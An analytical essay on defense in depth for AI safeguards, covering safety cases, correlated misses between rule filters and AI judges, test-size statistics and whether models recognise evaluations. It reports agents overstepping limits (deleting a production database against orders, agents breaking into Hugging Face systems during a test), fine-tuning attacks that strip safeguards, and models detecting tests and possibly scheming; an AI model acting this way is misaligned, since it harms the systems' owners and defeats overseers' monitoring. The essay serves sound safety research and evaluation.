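O'Brien and colleagues call defense in depth a ubiquitous principle of safety engineering, "also known as the *Swiss Cheese model*", and cite Reason's 1990 work. Their wording combines a way of designing protection with an explanation of accidents. Layers might work well even if latent conditions explained few accidents, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

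Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, would also question whether O'Brien and colleagues have more than one layer. She complains that some practitioners confuse a donut with Swiss cheese. The donut is a language model, and the hole is its tendency to make mistakes and be tricked. Further training can shrink the hole, which gives what she calls a sprinkled donut, but the model is still only one layer.

Baracaldo is harsher about written instructions, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one example, an AI agent deleted a company's production database after its user had clearly told it not to change anything. Denying the agent permission to delete the database would have been a separate layer. She calls the donut mistake common but gives no figures.

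The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues help show how far her rule works. They studied open-weight language models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't rely on filters running on its own servers to protect such a model, so the safeguards have to be inside it. The team removed text related to biological threats from the models' training data. For some models they also used circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

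They then tried to undo these safeguards. One attack was fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, in this case on the kind of text that the team had removed. Models with filtered training data resisted up to 10,000 steps of it, over ten times as many as models whose safeguards came only from later training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when given the abstracts. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted this second attack. When the team combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts, none of the models resisted.

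The two methods made up for each other's weaknesses against either attack alone, as separate layers should, but both failed against the two attacks combined. The number of useful layers therefore depends on the attack, which is why process engineers analyze one scenario at a time.

Baracaldo's rule is a cautious way to count layers, because someone who can alter a model may be able to weaken every defense inside it. But the count would not reflect the benefit of adding circuit breaking to a model. Counting by location can also overcount, since two filters in different places may miss the same request if both use the same underlying model. Baracaldo avoids the most obvious case of this by warning against having a model guard itself.

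### What would defeat a safety argument?

A developer can state its reliance on layers more precisely in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defense software already have to produce safety cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this requirement makes the developer responsible for showing that its product stays within the regulator's risk limits.

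A testable safety case must state the hazard, the limit, the evidence, and a result that would make the developer give up its conclusion. The table applies these requirements to three published claims or commitments. None is a complete safety case, so the table shows how specific each one is, not whether the system is safe.

| | O'Brien and colleagues on filtered training data | OpenAI on the safeguards in its products | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in Bengio and colleagues' summary |
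|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or commitment | Filtering makes a model much harder to retrain for dangerous biology | These safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe | OpenAI will halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until its safeguards are good enough |
| Hazard | Someone alters a public model to recover dangerous knowledge | A model compromises computer systems during a test | Unprecedented new ways to cause severe harm |
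| Limit | Scores near random guessing, 25 percent on four-option questions | A relative improvement, without a maximum rate | The company's "Critical" standard for safeguards |
| Evidence | Attacks of up to 10,000 training steps | A drop of over 100 times in the tendency to compromise systems; many flagged actions in records of the incident | Tests of capability, followed by an assessment of safeguards |
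| Defeating result | An attack of that size restores the knowledge | The safeguards miss similar behavior, but how often is unclear | None; OpenAI could break the commitment, but a test could not refute it |

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to meeting the requirements, and they report the combined attack that defeats their own defenses. It is less clear how far their results apply to real attackers, because their models were small and the main benchmark uses fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run more.

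The researchers suggest that good training data would be harder for an attacker to obtain. The benchmark they used and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But they accept that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data affects an attack's success. Another team can check their claim about the benchmark, but their argument about real attackers depends partly on a guess about costs.

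OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. If the original rate were 10 percent, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.1 percent, or one compromise in 1,000 runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of runs and how much damage each compromise could do.

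OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is useful evidence, but a flagged action might not be stopped in time, and OpenAI knew what had gone wrong when it chose this test. A harder test would use new kinds of misbehavior and give the system's developers no details beforehand.

The Preparedness Framework is mainly a promise about what OpenAI will do. Outsiders could tell if the company broke it if they knew its test results. But Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

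A failed search for a dangerous capability does not prove that a model is safe, and several developers have handled this testability problem sensibly. In 2025, they strengthened their safeguards because a new model had triggered an early warning, or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

A more complete claim about a chatbot might look like this. The company says that at most 1 percent of serious attempts to get forbidden biological instructions will get past all its safeguards. It defines a serious attempt as one working day by a skilled tester. It then arranges 300 attempts and writes down beforehand what each outcome would mean:

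- If none succeeds, the company will keep the claim. With a true rate of 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time.
- If eight or more succeed, the company will withdraw the claim and restrict the chatbot. With a true rate of 1 percent, this would happen only about 1 percent of the time.
- If between one and seven succeed, it will run more tests before relying on the claim.

The company should also withdraw the claim if testers find a trick that works every time, even if only one tester finds it. Otherwise it would count a method that anyone could copy as one success in 300.

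### Did OpenAI name the weaknesses before the incident?

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident resembles Reason's explanations of accidents. It describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. Investigators can produce a list like this after almost any accident, so the explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had named the same weaknesses as risks beforehand.

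OpenAI had named the general hazard before the agents broke in. It had spent about a decade studying models that cheat to earn a reward. On May 28, about six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers some internal uses of models because of risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". But that phrase would fit nearly any escape from human control, and it doesn't identify a weakness in any particular defense.

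OpenAI's records contained evidence of the more specific weaknesses. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI therefore had a warning that many tasks might be impossible, but not that impossible tasks would lead models to attack other systems.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had also observed unapproved messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a related problem in early July did not realize how important the messages were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight,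 some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

So OpenAI had stated the broad risk, and its staff had observed some of the specific weaknesses, but the public evidence does not show that anyone had recorded those weaknesses as risks to containment. The technical report lists dangers the controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled network activity, but OpenAI wrote that list after the incident. A risk register from June would be better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a risk register as a list of risks with their priorities, owners and plans for reducing them. If OpenAI had one, it could show whether impossible tasks or messages between agents were already listed as risks.

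The outside investigation could not settle this question because it covered only a period after the warnings of May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to examine only July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

To support the word "rare", OpenAI would also need to give a base rate. Its report describes related behavior in training runs in May, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during tests. The full combination may still be rare, but some of its parts seem fairly common. To find out which parts matter most, OpenAI would also have to look for impossible tasks, long attempts and messages between agents in runs that ended safely.

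### When is broad language good enough?

Bengio and colleagues have good reasons to use "layer" loosely. They write for governments and do not make specific policy recommendations. They also cover many developers with different safeguards, so no single failure rate could describe them all. A comparison with vaccines, masks and hand-washing helps a minister understand why several imperfect measures may be worth having. With such a wide definition, she could also see that regulating laboratory supplies might still help when a chatbot's filters fail.

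They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and that defense in depth may do less about systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market. Their description of layered defenses is meant to illustrate a general idea, so it would be a mistake to expect a probability of failure from it.

The same language is inadequate when a company uses it to justify releasing a particular model. According to the caption of the Swiss cheese diagram, layering "can offer much stronger protection". This is reasonable as a general statement, but a regulator deciding about one model needs to know whether that model's layers provide such protection, and against which hazard.

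She could let companies write as broadly as they like in a summary, but count a safeguard in favor of release only if it meets the four criteria that process engineers apply to a layer. The company would also have to say which test result would remove the safeguard from the count, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. Under these rules, a filter could count but a "strong safety culture" could not, although the tests should reveal whether staff ignored the filter's alarms.

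## Can the joint failure of AI safeguards be measured?

A regulator who tests each safeguard separately learns how often each one misses a dangerous request, but not how often they all miss the same one. This joint failure rate matters most for a layered defense. A company can measure the rate within limits, but it first has to state exactly what it is claiming.

### A claim that a test could refute

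Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its databases. Two safeguards examine each action before it takes effect: a list of fixed rules, and a second AI model that acts as a judge. The company could simply say that it has defense in depth, or it could make this claim:

*In version 3 of our system, when the agent attempts a destructive action of the kinds in our test plan, both safeguards let it through at most 0.1 percent of the time. We claim this with 95 percent confidence until March 31, or until anyone changes the agent, the judge or the rules.*

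| Part of the claim | In the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3 | The company replaces the judge and keeps quoting the old results |
| Population of attempts | The destructive actions in the test plan | Easy attempts hide failures on hard ones |
| Failure criterion | Both safeguards let the action through | One tester counts a request for human review as a success, another as a failure |
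| Bound | 0.1 percent | No result is bad enough to refute the claim |
| Confidence | 95 percent | A short run of lucky tests seems sufficient |
| Expiry | March 31, or any change | Nobody knows when to test again |

The confidence level means that a system with a true rate above 0.1 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. A claim like this could be one step in a safety case.

### How correlation changes the result

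If two safeguards each miss a share p of the attempts, they both miss the same attempt at this rate:

joint failure = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

The first term is what you get by multiplying. The phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same attempts. If each safeguard misses 10 percent:

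φ = 0: 0.1² = 0.01, or 1 percent

φ = 0.5: 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent

| Phi | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A phi of 0.1 is a weak correlation, but it makes the two better safeguards fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. As with the beta factor at chemical plants, correlation increases the joint failure rate by the largest factor when the individual layers rarely fail.

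### Why separate safeguards miss the same cases

AI safeguards can be correlated even if they have no parts in common, like the two alarms at a depot that sometimes postpones maintenance. Suppose 20 percent of dangerous attempts are hard to recognize, and each of two safeguards misses half of these and none of the rest. Each then misses 10 percent of all attempts. If the safeguards fail independently on the hard attempts, both miss a quarter of those, or 5 percent of all attempts. That is five times the 1 percent we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, and the phi coefficient between their failures is 0.44.

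Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule. They were studying systems in which several teams write a program for the same task and the majority answer wins. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. For two programs chosen at random:

joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

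In the example, average difficulty is 0.1 and its variance is 0.04, so the probability that both programs fail is 0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from inputs that never come up. Choosing programmers who never speak to one another doesn't make the failures independent, because the same inputs are still hard for all of them.

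*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an early experiment that supports this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (the safety engineer who later criticized Reason's model) compared 27 programs that people had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the two kinds of difficulty go together. Suppose each safeguard still has its own hard 20 percent and misses half of it:

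| Attempts that are hard for both | Both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.17 |
| 4% | 1% | 0 |
| None | 0% | −0.11 |

If no case is hard for both safeguards, the pair misses fewer cases than two independent safeguards would. So a company choosing a second safeguard should look for one with different hard cases, even if it misses slightly more cases overall.

Adding safeguards of the same kind helps much less. The table compares three situations in which each safeguard misses 10 percent of attempts. In the middle column, 20 percent of attempts are hard to catch, and every safeguard misses half of them. In the last column, 4.7 percent of attempts get past every safeguard of this kind, and each safeguard also misses one in 18 of the rest.

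| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 20% hard cases | All miss, with 4.7% unstoppable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

With two safeguards, the last two columns are identical, and phi is the same for both systems. With five, one system fails more than seven times as often as the other. This example shows why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. A company with five safeguards has to test all five on the same attempts, because the results for pairs don't determine the result for the whole set.

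The theory is better at explaining why safeguards fail together than at predicting how often they will. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the varying-difficulty model essentially conceptual, because the figures it needs are hard to estimate. Nobody has a list of all future attempts to get past the safeguards, with a difficulty score for each.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

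For some safeguards, researchers have only been able to reason about shared failures, not measure them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend.

They asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's cost.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
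- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways elsewhere.

The table counts the conditions that threaten each technique, according to the summary table in their paper.

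| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they like | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
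| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns behind a behavior | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts, but its designers try to avoid giving it goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to companies' current training methods, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, five of which also threaten human feedback. A company that used all three would have much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Under Baracaldo's rule, they would count as only one layer anyway, because all three are ways of training a single model.

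Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair. Only one condition, dangerous generalization, threatens both, and it also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. But Dung and Mai say it is an open question whether debate works in practice, and they don't know whether the two techniques are compatible.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their text and table sometimes disagree. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that the AIs working on its subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two.

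Even a correct table would not give a rate of joint failure without estimates of how likely each condition is and how often each technique would fail under it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that safety training generalizes dangerously. If two techniques each failed half the time when that happened, independently of each other, the overall chance of both failing this way would be 0.5 percent. If both always failed when it happened, the chance would be 2 percent. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness whenever it brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so their table treats the two cases alike.

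### Two AI judges, or a judge and a list of rules?

Joint failure is much easier to measure for safeguards that examine individual actions, like those on the database agent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, assembled 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, each labeled allow, warn or block. Five safeguards then classified the actions. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

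A safeguard misses when it fails to stop one of the 560 actions labeled "block". It can also refer an action to a person for review, which is a miss only if no one is there to review it. Yang therefore calculated every result twice, once counting referrals as misses and once not.

If referrals count as catches, the rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about eight of the same actions, and they both missed the same seven. Haiku also missed 10.5 percent. If its misses were independent of Opus's, the two would share about six, but they shared 29, or 5.2 percent of the actions. The phi coefficient for Haiku and Opus works out at 0.43, almost the same as in the example with 20 percent hard cases.

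| Safeguards | Actions that all of them missed, if referrals count as catches | If referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| All four judges and the rules | 2 | 2 |
| Opus and the rules | 7 | 7 |

Opus and the rules did much better than three judges. Whether they did better than four depends on how referrals are counted, because GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. If somebody reviews those actions in time, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4 percent. If nobody does, its miss rate is 9.8 percent, about the same as Opus's. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals counted as misses, so a claim must define failure before it can be checked.

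Yang also expressed the results as an equivalent number of independent layers. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent, a joint miss rate of 1 percent counts as two layers, 5 percent as 1.3, and 10 percent as one. When referrals were counted as misses, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. The typical phi was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules paired with a judge.

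Using judges from different companies did little to make their misses less correlated. Yang tested another judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions. Its misses were correlated with those of all four other judges about as strongly as the misses of Anthropic's models were with one another. This fits earlier work by Goel and colleagues, which, according to Ghanem, found that language models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable.

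Improving one safeguard did not always help either. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by 20 percent, and a company that reported only that layer's miss rate would have reported an improvement. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so the whole system was no safer on these tests.

### How far can these results be trusted?

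Despite the near-zero correlation between the rules and the judges, Yang concludes that "independence was not established". Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang decided to count a pair of safeguards as independent only if their odds ratio, another measure of how strongly their misses go together, was within a factor of two of the value for independence. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with anything from a negative correlation to a strong positive one.

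The cause of the judges' joint failures is also unclear. To estimate how much came from shared difficulty, Yang scored each action by how many of the other safeguards missed it. The estimates ranged from 32 to 62 percent of the joint failures, depending on which safeguards went into the score and how referrals were counted. The rest might come from a flaw the judges share, or from difficulty the score didn't capture. A company can measure joint failure on a fixed set of actions without knowing the cause, but it needs some idea of the cause to predict whether the next judge it buys will have the same weakness.

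Yang's project developed both the rules and the three collections. The team tuned the rules on one collection and added more rules after finding gaps with another. The rules missed about 6 percent of dangerous actions in those two collections but 53 percent in the third, which covered areas the rules weren't designed for. A safeguard that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

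Yang also tested the safeguards on a set of risky commands from another research team. Every safeguard missed most of them, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete correlation and independence. So the advice to combine different kinds of safeguard has some support, but the figure of two full layers may not hold elsewhere.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the earlier study that Yang builds on, found that most of its seven safeguards against chatbot misuse also tended to fail together. It warns that nobody can measure this correlation for a safeguard that almost never fails.

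One accident during data collection shows why a claim should name the system version. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had replied. A company that didn't keep this record could make a claim about a different judge from the one it tested.

### What 3,000 tests can show

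Suppose the company runs 3,000 tests on its database agent, and the two safeguards never fail together. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no joint failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0497

or just under 5 percent. The company can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. A handy approximation is that after n tests with no failures, the upper limit is 3 divided by n.

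| Bound on joint failure | Tests needed, if there are no joint failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

One joint failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent, and the company would have to withdraw its claim. Smaller tests give much higher limits. In one of Yang's collections, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judges, but that only puts the joint failure rate below about 2.3 percent.

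Testing the safeguards separately may save effort, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together. If each one catches all 3,000 attempts, each has a miss rate below about 0.1 percent. The company then knows only that the joint rate is also below about 0.1 percent, because two safeguards can't fail together more often than either fails alone. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million, which is a thousand times lower, but this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The tests provide no evidence for that assumption because they recorded no misses to compare.

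The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 tests are independent. Testers often reword one idea many times. If the 3,000 attempts were 100 versions each of 30 ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the company would effectively have only 30 tests. With no failures in 30 tests, the limit would be 9.5 percent.

### Attackers and rare disasters

The most serious difficulty is making the tests represent what the system will face. The share of dangerous actions that Yang's rule layer missed rose from 6 percent to 53 percent when the kind of action changed, even with no attacker trying to defeat it. An attacker would look for the actions that both safeguards miss. Yang did not test adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each attempt, and warns against treating two apparently independent layers as protection from them.

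Even if each attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A company concerned about determined attackers should therefore count attackers instead of attempts. Suppose ten skilled testers make 300 attempts each and none succeeds. Despite the 3,000 failed attempts, the company has tested only ten attackers, so it can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 26 percent of such attackers would succeed. To get that figure below 1 percent, it would need about 300 testers, all of whom failed.

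Even then, the result would apply to attackers with the same skills, time and tools as the testers. Someone may later find a better method of attack that the test couldn't have included. An expiry date limits how long the company relies on an old result, but doesn't guarantee that the result will hold until then.

For rare disasters, the required bound on the joint failure rate may be far lower than testing can establish. If people made ten million dangerous requests a year, a joint failure rate of 0.1 percent would let 10,000 through. That might be tolerable for rude jokes, but not for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. Three million tests might establish a bound of one in a million, which would still allow ten requests through a year. Testers also can't draw a representative sample of AI catastrophes, because there have been none. They have to use milder cases and assume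 that the safeguards would respond to catastrophic ones in the same way.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Testing also assumes that an AI model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333).

Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

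These scores measure how well models can detect a test when asked, since Li and colleagues told them to look for signs of one. A model that can do this may not check for one unprompted, or may not act differently if it detects one. The results also depended somewhat on method. Which model had produced a record accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, and every model rated Claude's conversations as more like real use.

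The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted or removed a model's reasoning about being tested. In one, this changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, it had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. That result is reassuring for those models and that kind of question, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect when a model has more to gain from behaving well in a test.

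*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

The error could go in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a model that OpenAI trained not to scheme. The model took fewer covert actions in tests afterward, but it had also become more aware of its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. The paper recommends restricting a safety claim to the conditions that the tests support.

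Making tests more realistic should help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between models that recognize a test by its artificial surroundings and models that become suspicious because of the task itself. More realistic surroundings can fix the first problem, but the second may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to AI. If a task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, though, the test may still be a fair guide to how the model would behave.

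For the database agent, the fixed rules give the same verdict on the same text whether or not it is part of a test. The judge's verdict might change if it recognizes a test, and the agent might propose different actions. If the agent proposed more dangerous actions, and the judge missed a larger share of them, when they treated the situation as real, the tests would underestimate both rates.

### What can be measured now, and what rests on judgment

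The company can therefore support some parts of its claim with measurements, but other parts depend on what its staff believe about attackers, models and future use.

| Part of the argument | What the company can measure now | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which model and rules handled each test | Whether an update is too small to matter |
| Attempts | How often each safeguard misses the attempts in a fixed collection | Whether future attempts will resemble the collection |
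| Joint failure | How often all the safeguards miss the same attempt | Whether an untested safeguard would have the same weaknesses |
| Attackers | How many skilled testers succeed in a stated time | Whether real attackers will be more skilled or patient |
| Test recognition | Whether the model can identify tests, and whether its behavior changes when researchers alter its beliefs about them | What it would do in a real case with much higher stakes |
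| Severe harm | How the safeguards handle milder cases | Whether severe cases would go the same way, and what rate is tolerable |

The company can turn some of these judgments into predictions. For example, it might write down that at least 95 percent of the dangerous actions its agent attempts in real use will be of kinds the test plan covers. It could then check the logs each month and withdraw the claim if the share fell below 95 percent.

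Actions that both safeguards let through would be the hardest to check, because nothing in the logs would mark the dangerous ones. Somebody would have to review a sample of them. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no dangerous actions about 90 percent of the time. Reviewers would do better to check every action that deleted data or changed who had access to it, and a random sample of the rest.
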